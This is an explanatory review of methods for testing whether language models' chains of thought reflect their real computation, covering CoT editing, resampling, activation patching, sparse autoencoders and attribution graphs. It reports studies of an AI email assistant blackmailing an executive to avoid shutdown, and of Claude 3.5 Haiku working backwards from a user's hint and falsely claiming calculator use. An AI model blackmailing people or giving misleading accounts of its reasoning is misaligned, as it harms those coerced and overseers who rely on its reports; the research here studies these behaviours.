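Researchers can change the CoT as well as the prompt. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut each CoT short after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. The CoT changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The edit clearly affected the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) changes the numbers in a step only slightly and classes the step as "decorative" if this has little effect on the answer.

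An unchanged answer after an inserted error is harder to interpret, because the model may not have used the step or may have noticed the error and corrected it. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) tested seven kinds of change to the CoTs of nine open models, on problems that all nine had solved. Most models nearly always recovered. For example, after the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and continued correctly, so it had processed the inserted sentence even though its answer stayed the same.

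Paraphrasing has side effects too. Lanham and colleagues found that accuracy stayed about the same when they reworded the CoT, and took this as evidence that the exact phrasing carries no hidden information. When von Recum and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the reasoning, accuracy fell more consistently than after any of their other edits. Expressions of doubt fell from about 15% of sentences to 8% after a paraphrase. The rewriting kept the mathematics but removed the hesitation that often leads a model to check its work.

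### Letting the model write the alternative

Resampling avoids foreign text by having the model write the replacement. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a CoT just before a chosen sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times. They do the same from just after the sentence and compare the answers. Some of the new continuations begin by restating the original sentence in other words, so the researchers leave those out:

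importance(sentence) = KL(answers when a different sentence takes its place ‖ answers when it stays)

They applied this to 20 CoTs by a small reasoning model on hard mathematics problems. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, while each of the other four 6s takes four. The model's early reasoning led towards 20, which counts four binary digits for every base-16 digit. In sentence 13 the model set out to convert the number to decimal, and far more continuations from that point reached 19.

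Stopping the model at sentence 13 and making it answer does not reveal this, because the model has planned the conversion but not yet done it. Across the 20 chains of thought, sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty were more important than calculations, which often follow from an earlier plan.

Replacing a sentence does not always remove its idea, because the model may return to it later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore measure a sentence's importance using only continuations in which its idea never comes back. They studied a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair, and some models blackmail him. The CoTs contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival", which look like the motive. In four models, these sentences had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower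 than that of sentences about planning the blackmail.

The result for plans partly follows from the measure, since a continuation that never returns to a blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail. The near-zero result for survival is harder to attribute to the measure. But it covers only the sentences in the reasoning text, and Macar and colleagues accept that a black-box test can't show whether self-preservation plays a role inside the model.

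The researchers also inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by the researchers, or taken from another model or a different chain of thought, barely changed the blackmail rate. Similar sentences resampled from the model itself at that point had larger effects, and in some cases ended the blackmail altogether. One likely reason is that the model did not react to 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with only 11.4% of the resampled ones.

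Resampling can also track how an unmentioned influence builds up over a CoT. Macar and colleagues took 40 CoTs that ended on a hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. Like Zaman and Srivastava, they attached these to the question without the hint, but they added one sentence at a time and sampled 100 answers after each. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the prompt included a hint. A test that deletes one sentence at a time could easily miss an influence spread across many sentences.

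### When the test changes what it measures

Editing a CoT can put a model in a situation that its own writing would rarely produce, and the model may then work out its answer differently. Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University showed this in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026), using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to add pairs of three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, the CoT adds 400, then 30, then 5. If the model uses its written steps, changing "511 + 30" to "611 + 30" should change the next number from 541 to 641. The expected change occurred 39.3% of the time on average across five kinds of step, which suggests that the model mostly ignores its own working.

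Editing the step that adds the tens produced the expected change just 21.1% of the time. The researchers repeated this edit while forcing the attention heads to use patterns recorded from unedited sums, so that the model could not redirect its attention in response to the error. This raised the rate to 73.3%. With patterns recorded from edited sums, the rate was 14.7%, so fixing the attention alone did not cause the rise. The model apparently relies on the written number normally but uses other information when the number looks wrong.

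The higher figure may not be the true one, because combining a wrong number with the attention pattern of an error-free sum also creates an artificial state. The experiment also covers only easy arithmetic, where the model may not need the text. Kang and colleagues expect the problem to persist on harder tasks, since each step is still fairly easy.

The problem would be less serious if models were poor at noticing edits. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, asked four large open models whether their CoTs had been altered. Even when warned that this was possible, the models did only slightly better than guessing, and often no better when half the CoT was missing. Without a warning, they performed at chance. These models are therefore unlikely to recognise such an experiment and deliberately change their answers. However, a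 network's attention can shift in response to an edit even if the model can't report the edit. Also, none of the study's six main kinds of edit introduced a wrong calculation, which is what caused the shift in the Brown experiment.

Resampling is a better answer to the objection, but it works only where the model sometimes writes something different. If the model always writes 541 at a certain point, there is no alternative to compare. Resampling also takes a lot of computation. The CoTs in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence means generating more than 14,000 for one CoT. Outsiders often can't use resampling on the leading commercial models because, as Napa and colleagues point out, the interfaces don't let users supply the start of a CoT.

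Concept edits to the prompt are less prone to this problem. A question in which the rich man asks for help is as natural as one in which the low-income man does, and users could plausibly send either. Deleting single words is riskier because it can leave a prompt unlike anything a person would write.

### How the model used the factor

A large effect shows that a factor changed the answer, but not how the model used it. In the bake sale question, Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes GPT-4o refuse to choose between the men once the prompt mentions their wealth. GPT-4o may refuse automatically whenever a prompt combines a social group with an unflattering trait, or it may initially favour the stereotyped answer and then correct it. Either process could produce the effect of 0.64 and an explanation that leaves out wealth. Further edits to the question, such as asking who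 is more competent, could narrow the possibilities, but like any black-box test, they can't show the process itself.

Sentence-level methods come a little closer to an explanation. Macar and colleagues had the small model Qwen3-8B assess eight CVs under different names. They estimate that the sentences in its CoTs account for 77.5% of the difference in its decisions between Black female and White male names. They based this estimate on which sentences appeared alongside which decisions, not on an intervention. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't explain how a name makes the model more likely to write one sentence than another.

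## How can changing a model's activations show what caused an output?

Editing the prompt can show that the false line changed the triangle answer from 30 to 32, but not how the figure in that line affected the answer inside the network. To find out, researchers overwrite some of the network's activations, the numbers it computes partway through, and let the remaining layers run on the altered values.

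### Copying an activation between runs

The standard method is activation patching. It needs two prompts that match token for token except in one detail, so that every activation in one run has a counterpart in the other. For the triangle, one prompt could contain the true line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 30 cm" and the other the false line ending in 32 cm. The researcher runs the model three times:

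1. In the clean run, the model reads the true line and answers 30. The researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the false line and answers 32.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the false line again, but the researcher replaces one activation, at one layer and one token position, with its counterpart from the clean run.

The usual measure is a difference in logits, the token scores that the model turns into probabilities. Here it is the logit of 30 minus the logit of 32. Suppose this difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2.6 in the patched run. Then:

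effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (2.6 + 3) ÷ (4 + 3) = 0.8

Patching that one activation closes 80% of the gap between the two runs. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can also be below 0 or above 1.

Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the difference between the prompts affects the answer. In the early layers, the effect should be largest at the figure, because the prompts differ only there. In later layers, it should appear at the last position, where the model produces its answer. The researcher can then patch single attention heads in the layers between to find the ones that moved information about the figure to the last position.

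The map covers only what differs between the two prompts. A component that recognises a question about a perimeter has almost the same activation in both runs, so patching it gives a score of about 0, even if the model could not answer without it. Zhang and Nanda (2024) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that changing the measure or the way the prompt is corrupted can also change which components the method identifies.

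### Enough for the answer, or needed for it

Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary for that answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* why the two tests can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce 30, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one doesn't change the answer. If the model needs both heads, restoring one doesn't bring the answer back, but corrupting one is enough to lose it.

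Two other interventions do not need a matched prompt. Ablation removes a component's output, and steering adds a chosen direction to an activation.

| Intervention | What the researcher inserts | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Patching, clean into corrupted | The value from the clean run | The value is enough to restore the answer in that run |
| Patching, corrupted into clean | The value from the corrupted run | The clean answer needed the original value |
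| Ablation | Zero, or the component's average over many prompts | The output needed the component |
| Steering | The original value plus a chosen direction, at a chosen strength | The direction can control the output |

Steering is the weakest of these methods for explaining an output. Adding a direction for French to a model's activations may make it answer in French, but this does not explain why it answered in English before.

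### Testing a proposed algorithm

Patching can locate an important activation without revealing what it represents. In causal abstraction, a framework from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, the researcher starts with a guess about the algorithm the model uses. For the triangle, the guess might be that the model first calculates the hypotenuse c from the legs a and b, then computes a + b + c. The researcher aligns c with a part of the network, such as the activation at one layer and position, and tests this alignment with an interchange intervention.

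This test uses two questions without hints. The triangle in the base question has legs 5 and 12, so its hypotenuse c is 13 and the answer, its perimeter, is 30. The triangle in the source question has legs 3 and 4, so c is 5. In the algorithm, replacing 13 with 5 while keeping the base legs gives 5 + 12 + 5 = 22. The researcher makes the corresponding change in the network by copying the activation aligned with c from the source run into the base run.

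If the network also outputs 22, this is good evidence for the alignment, because no right triangle has those sides and the model is unlikely to produce 22 by accident. If it still outputs 30, the activation does not affect the output as c would. An output of 12, the perimeter of the source triangle, would mean that the activation carried information about the whole triangle, not just its hypotenuse.

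Interchange accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. Some pairs may match even if the part of the network being tested does nothing, because the base and source have the same hypotenuse and the algorithm predicts no change. Even a high score on well-chosen pairs does not rule out a different algorithm that fits equally well.

### When no single neuron holds the variable

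A network may spread c over many neurons that also store other values. Suppose two neurons store c + a and c − a, so that c is their average. They hold 18 and 8 on the base question, where c is 13, and 8 and 2 on the source question, where c is 5. Copying only the first neuron from the source gives 8 and 8, and the later layers would treat the pair as c = 8 and a = 0, which doesn't match the source's value of c.

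The solution is to replace the activation only along one direction, or within a subspace made of several directions:

patched = base + P(source − base)

P keeps the part of the difference that lies in the chosen subspace. Here the difference is (−10, −6), and its part along the direction (1, 1) is (−8, −8). Adding that to (18, 8) gives (10, 0), which means the hypotenuse c has changed to 5 and the leg a is still 5.

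In a real network, nobody knows the direction in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which learns the direction from examples. The search rotates the axes of the activation, swaps the values on the first few new axes between the source and base runs, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeats this over many pairs. Finally, the researcher measures interchange accuracy on pairs that the search has not used.

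In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied an extended version of distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to say whether a price lay between two limits. They found that Alpaca solves the task with two true-or-false variables, one for whether the price is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit.

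### Explanations that name a missing step

Several recent studies apply some of these methods to what models write about their reasoning. NeuroFaith, a method by Bhan and colleagues, tests explanations that a model writes after its answer, not CoTs. It checks whether a step named in the explanation also appears in the model's activations. The test uses two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. To reach the answer, Sweden, a model would normally have to identify Ingmar Bergman first.

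The researchers asked two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, for an answer and then a short explanation. They took the activation at the last token of the film's title from each of seven early-to-middle layers, and inserted each one into a second prompt that asked the model to describe it. They counted an explanation as faithful if the person it named appeared in at least one of these descriptions. By this measure, only 22.8% of the smaller model's explanations and 23.6% of the larger model's were faithful.

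The descriptions contained the correct intermediate step for only 17.8% and 21.6% of questions, while the explanations named it for 62.3% and 52.9%. Bhan and colleagues read many of the mismatches on correctly answered questions as "parroting", where the model supplies the expected reason without having used it. But the decoding may also have missed the step, which could be present in a layer they did not examine or in a form the method cannot decode. They warn that their choice of layers may be too narrow. The published breakdown also contains an error, since the shares of five supposedly separate cases for the larger model add up to 104%.

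A match would not show what caused the answer either, because NeuroFaith reads activations without changing them. An interchange intervention could test this. A researcher could take the part of the activation that represents the director from a run about *Amarcord*, by the Italian Federico Fellini, and insert it into the original run to see whether the answer changes from Sweden to Italy. Swapping the whole activation would be too crude, because it would probably replace the representation of the film as well.

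### Where in the text the influence ends

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, intervened on the written steps but measured the result in logits, which can register a loss of confidence even when the answer stays the same. They corrupted one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", deleted everything after it, and compared the margin between the correct answer and its closest rival:

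loss of confidence = (clean margin − corrupted margin) ÷ |clean margin| × 100

They used 100 examples from each of three tasks: matching brackets, logic puzzles about invented categories, and school mathematics.

| Model | Mathematics: loss | Logic: loss | Logic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 20.6% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96.1% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61.5% | −52.5% | 99% |

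The negative value means Gemma became more confident in the correct answer after the corruption. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had already computed the answer and that the CoT only distracted it. However, each corrupted CoT was shorter than the original, so deleting text may have caused some of the rise in confidence.

Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the way through the CoT, after which the steps have little influence or even a harmful one. This pattern is not fully consistent, since in the logic task the most influential step for both Llama and DeepSeek was the last of 16, which left no later steps to prune. A small loss late in the CoT is also ambiguous, as they acknowledge, because the earlier steps may already have been enough for the answer.

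On the bracket task, a classifier could read the current nesting depth from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, yet Gemma got none of the answers right.

### Moving a CoT's activations into a direct answer

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, patched activations in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, as it worked on 32 arithmetic word problems. In the clean run, the model wrote out its reasoning before the phrase "The answer is", while in the corrupted run it went straight to that phrase. For every token of the chain of thought, they took the output of each attention head and inserted it into the corrupted run at the point where the answer begins.

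No single head made a meaningful difference. The researchers therefore grouped the CoT tokens by part of speech, selected the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all the selected heads together. They measured how far the model's predictions in the patched run were from those in the CoT run, using a variant of KL divergence that ranges from 0 to about 0.69. They also calculated the normalised effect, as in the triangle example, on the margin between the correct answer and the closest alternative.

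| What they inserted into the direct run | Distance from the CoT run | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.387 | 0 |
| Activations from the CoT for the same problem | 0.242 | 0.178 |
| Activations from the CoT for a different problem | 0.259 | 0.096 |
| Random numbers | 0.402 | −0.003 |

Activations from the right CoT help with the answer, but not much of that help is specific to the problem. A CoT about different people and numbers produced almost 90% of the reduction in distance and about half of the effect on the margin. Dura and colleagues suggest that the heads carry general support for reasoning. Part of this could simply be a higher probability for a certain kind of number. The measures also cover only the first token of the answer, which in Qwen models is a single digit.

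They then tested whether the model needs the selected heads by setting them to zero while it wrote its CoT. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0%, compared with 37.5% when they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. This shows that the model needs the selected heads to solve the problems, but not that they do the arithmetic, because without them the model also left out the phrase that introduces its answer and mixed up the problem with the worked example in the prompt.

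### Removing what two routes share

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, asked whether a model relies on the same features when it answers directly and when it answers after a CoT. They used five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of questions on science, logic and mathematics. They kept only the questions where both routes led to the same answer. At the position of the answer, a sparse autoencoder split the activation from each route into features. The researchers then subtracted the features that were active in both from the activation in the direct run, and measured the fall in the probability of the answer:

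Δp = p(answer, activation intact) − p(answer, shared features removed)

The values below are averages over all layers. The third column gives the result of removing random features active only in the direct run, matched to the shared features by the total size of the change. The last column gives the result of removing the most strongly active features, equal in number to the shared set.

| Model and task | Shared | Random, matched | Strongest |
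|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, easy science | 0.924 | 0.139 | 0.935 |
| Qwen3-8B, logic | 0.642 | 0.141 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.169 | 0.066 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, easy science | 0.371 | 0.173 | 0.366 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logic | 0.145 | 0.065 | 0.156 |

For the Qwen model on science and logic, the shared features matter far more than the others. Wang and colleagues describe the effect of random features as close to 0 throughout, but for Llama, random features have nearly half the effect of the shared features.

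A sufficiency test also gave mixed results. When the researchers kept only the shared features and discarded the rest of the activation, the answer's probability recovered fully on average, with a normalised score of 1.05, compared with 0.45 when they kept random features instead. For Llama on the logic questions, however, random features scored 0.92 and shared features 1.02, so almost any selection of features was enough.

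The absolute values are hard to compare between tasks and models. The fall cannot be larger than the probability the model originally gave the answer, so a low value in mathematics may only mean that the model was unsure without a CoT. The same problem affects the finding that larger models are more faithful. On the logic questions, the average fall was 0.642 for Qwen3-8B and 0.512 for Qwen3-1.7B, but as a share of the fall from removing every active feature, the two were much closer, at 96% and 90%.

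The study gives strong reason not to rely on overlap alone. Questions with above-average overlap between the two routes had a 54% chance of an above-average causal effect, compared with the 50% expected if overlap and effect were unrelated. Two runs can share many features that have little effect on the answer.

It is less clear that Δp measures the faithfulness of the text. Suppose the triangle prompt contains the false line, and the model answers 32 both directly and after a CoT that never mentions the line. Both runs may rely on a feature for the copied total. If so, removing that feature would sharply reduce the probability of 32, and the CoT would get a high faithfulness score despite leaving out the cause. Wang and colleagues found that important shared features do not always appear in the CoT. Δp is therefore better evidence that the direct answer and the answer after a CoT share an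 internal basis than that the CoT gives the real reasons.

### When other components take over

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant. McGrath and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it recalled facts, and found that a later layer often made up for part of the loss. This self-repair, which they called the Hydra effect, occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units and might have taught the model to cope with missing parts.

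Suppose an attention head adds 2 to the logit of the correct answer. If a researcher removes the head and later heads add 1.5 more than usual, the logit falls by only 0.5. This fall accurately measures the effect of removing the head, but it understates what the head contributed to the original answer. The researcher can therefore also calculate the head's direct contribution to the logit and compare it with the fall.

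The amount of repair after a component is removed is also unpredictable. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, but sometimes more than made up for the loss. The paper traced part of the repair to the step that rescales the activation before the model calculates its logits. Removing one large contribution changes the scale of all the others, so some apparent repair involves no backup component. Removing several suspected components together can reveal a backup, but it disturbs the network more than removing one.

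### Activations that no prompt would produce

An intervention can also have a large effect because it gives later layers activations unlike those they were trained on. If a head's output is always close to 5, replacing it with 0 may cause errors unrelated to the information the head carries. Using the head's average output is less disruptive, and using its output on a similar prompt is less disruptive still. Even then, the patched run combines activations from two runs in a way that may never occur naturally.

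The experiments by Dura and colleagues carry this risk because they move a head's output from one place to another, such as from the word "friends" in the middle of a CoT to the start of an answer. Their random numbers are a useful check on the averages, but a single case can prove little. In one problem, the random numbers raised the probability of the correct first token from 28.1% to 54.4%.

The same check weakens their test of necessity. When the researchers selected heads by how the model responded to random numbers and set those heads to zero, accuracy with a CoT fell to 12.5% or 28.1%, depending on the selection measure. Both figures are below the 37.5% for randomly chosen heads. Some heads therefore seem sensitive to any disturbance, and part of the drop to 0% may reflect this sensitivity rather than a special role in reasoning.

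### A dormant pathway

Patching a subspace can also mislead, because the patch can change the output exactly as predicted by switching on a route that the model was not using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a small network that takes a number x and returns it. Its three neurons hold x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron has no influence on the output and the second is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

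With a base input of 3 and a source input of 5, the neurons hold (3, 0, 3) and (5, 0, 5), a difference of (2, 0, 2). Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0) adds to the base values the part of this difference that lies in that direction, which is also (1, 1, 0). The neurons now hold (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

The patch produces the correct output for the source input without changing the third neuron, which carries x in every normal run. It picks up the difference between the inputs from the first neuron and passes it on through the second. Judged by the output alone, the direction appears to represent x. Distributed alignment search could select such a direction, because it searches for whatever produces the predicted output. Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in real language models, in tasks that involved recalling facts and working out which person a sentence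 refers to.

As a test, they suggest removing the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, then patching again. In the small network this leaves (0, 1, 0). The two runs do not differ along that direction, so the patch no longer has any effect, which reveals the illusion.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include the developers of distributed alignment search, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the test may reject good explanations. They also attribute the illusions reported in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

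The reply is a good reason not to treat the test as decisive, but the problem in the small network remains. The patched output there depends on a neuron that is inactive for every real input, so the patch cannot explain how the network produced its original output. A researcher who finds a promising direction in a language model therefore also needs to show that the later layers respond to it in unpatched runs.

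## Can a model's computation be traced as a readable circuit?

Activation patching can show that one activation affected an answer, but a model computes a great many activations between a prompt and the next token. To explain how the false line in the triangle prompt led to 32, researchers also need to know the steps in between and how each affected the next. They call the components and connections that carry out one behaviour a circuit. People can read a diagram of a circuit only if its parts stand for something they recognise, so researchers first look for such parts.

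### Why researchers turned away from neurons

The obvious parts of a circuit are the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. But few neurons have a single clear meaning. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

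*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation for why one neuron responds to unrelated concepts. The explanation is superposition, in which a model with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could represent cats with the first neuron, cars with the second and pianos with both. This works as long as cats and cars rarely appear together, but a researcher who studies only the first neuron will find that it responds to both cats and pianos.

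### Splitting an activation into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the three concepts from the two neurons. It is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W x + b)

x̂ = D f + d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The list f gives the strength of each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The SAE learns W, D, b and d. The first part of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding x, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

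If a piano produces the activation (3, 3), the SAE can rebuild it exactly from the cat and car features, each with strength 3, for a sparsity penalty of 6λ. It can also use a single piano feature that points equally along both neurons, with strength 4.24, for a penalty of 4.24λ. Training therefore favours a piano feature, provided pianos are common enough in the data to justify a place in the dictionary. The SAE is trained without labels, so researchers name the feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most.

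A feature with a clear label may have little effect on the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". Some features responded strongly when one name was the answer. Removing such a feature reduced the model's preference for the right name by 0.7 logits, compared with an average lead of 3.73. With fifteen of them removed together, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. The most selective features tended to have the weakest effects.

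### Building a model out of features

An SAE describes the activation at one point but not how the network gets from there to the next. For that, researchers use a transcoder, which receives the input of a feed-forward block and learns to predict the block's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here ŷ is the transcoder's prediction. Since the transcoder imitates what the block does, it can take the block's place.

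Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

The list a(ℓ) holds the feature activations at layer ℓ. JumpReLU keeps a value only if it exceeds a threshold. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty, λ Σ tanh(c‖Dᵢ‖aᵢ), where Dᵢ contains all of feature i's decoder vectors and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is only slightly larger for a strongly active feature than for a moderately active one.

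The cross-layer design shortens the explanation. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven features that all meant Copenhagen. The cross-layer version replaced them with features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read but may be less accurate, because features for Copenhagen and Denmark may reinforce each other over several layers of the original model.

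A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the feed-forward blocks and keeps the original attention layers. Ameisen and colleagues built one with 10 million features for a small 18-layer model. On prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement's most probable next token matched the original's 50% of the time. This choice of prompts excluded the easiest tokens, which would have inflated the figure.

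A replacement model that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add "error nodes", which restore the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one, and fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original only because the researchers have added whatever was missing, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

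### Drawing, pruning and testing the graph

An attribution graph shows how this corrected model produced one token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. Each edge has a strength:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Fixing the attention patterns and scaling factors makes these effects additive, so a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose the model is naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. If a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from a Texas feature, 1 from a feature for capitals and 0.5 from an error node, its total input is 4.5, and two-thirds of that comes from the Texas feature.

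Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, a program ignores the signs of the edges and converts each node's inputs into shares that add up to 1. It then multiplies the shares along every path. If Dallas supplies half the input to Texas, and Texas supplies two-thirds of the input to "Austin", this path gives Dallas a one-third influence on "Austin". With the shares in a matrix A, the influence over paths of every length is:

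B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The program removes nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes, which explain about 20% less of the behaviour than the full set.

Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand. To complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the model used three features for "digital" that respond to different spellings and contexts. All three matter here only because the word begins with D, so the researchers merged them. Grouping depends on judgement, and no automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried produced all the groupings they needed. *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole procedure for questions about state capitals, including sorting into 64 groups and writing the descriptions.

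The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model. They usually reverse the sign of a group of features and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Some agreement is automatic because the method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

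### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used these graphs to compare Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation with its written explanation of that computation. Given "calc: 36+59=", the model combined the results of two main parallel paths to get 95. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, features for the last digits led to a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, and then to a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

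The last-digit feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such a feature because a unit that only adds up its inputs cannot detect a particular sum in one step. If a "sum is 5" unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four numbers and so give the unit the same total input.

When the researchers asked the model to explain its answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They traced the answer again in this conversational setting and found the same two paths. The explanation is partly right, since the model did combine 6 and 9, but the graph contains no carrying.

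Interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. Suppressing the final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The answer of 98 does not by itself rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Better evidence against carrying is that suppressing the features for the final 6 left the approximate path mostly intact, and suppressing the approximate features did not affect the last-digit path. The two paths would not be so separate if the model had carried a 1 from the last digits to the tens.

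The model also uses the "6 + 9" addition-table feature in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where it predicts the year 1995, apparently by counting from when the journal began. Replacing this feature with one for "9 + 9" changed the prediction to 1998. The feature thus has the same function in quite different text, which supports its label.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Barez and colleagues class this as a "latent shortcut", in which the written account is "lossy, not false". That seems too generous, because the model claimed to have carried the 1, and there is no sign of that step in the graph or the interventions. The model also gave its account in reply to a later question, so the case does not show that a CoT written before the answer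 would have been wrong.

### Working backwards from a hint

In the second case, the reasoning comes before the answer. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a calculation that involved multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and told it that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model cannot directly compute this cosine, which is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4, as if it had calculated the cosine first.

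The researchers drew a graph for the point where the model wrote the 8 in 0.8. Features for the user's suggested answer, 4, and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed into a feature for "4 divided by 5 is 0.8". The model had worked backward from the user's answer to the cosine that would produce it. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8.

For comparison, the researchers used a similar problem with the square root of 0.64 in place of the cosine, and the graph showed the model working out the square root of 64. They then changed the user's suggested answer in both problems. The CoT always ended at the suggestion in the cosine problem, but in the square-root problem the model always found 8 and reached the correct answer.

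Changing the hint, a black-box test, is enough to show that the hint determined the cosine answer. The graph also shows how it did so, through a division that the CoT presents in reverse as a multiplication. The graph can't explain why the model used the hint in the first place, because that depends on attention.

In a version without a hint, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of calculation, so the researchers think the model guessed. They are less sure of this result, because the model might have done a calculation that their method could not detect.

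### What the graphs leave out

The researchers selected these successful examples. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small part of the mechanism.

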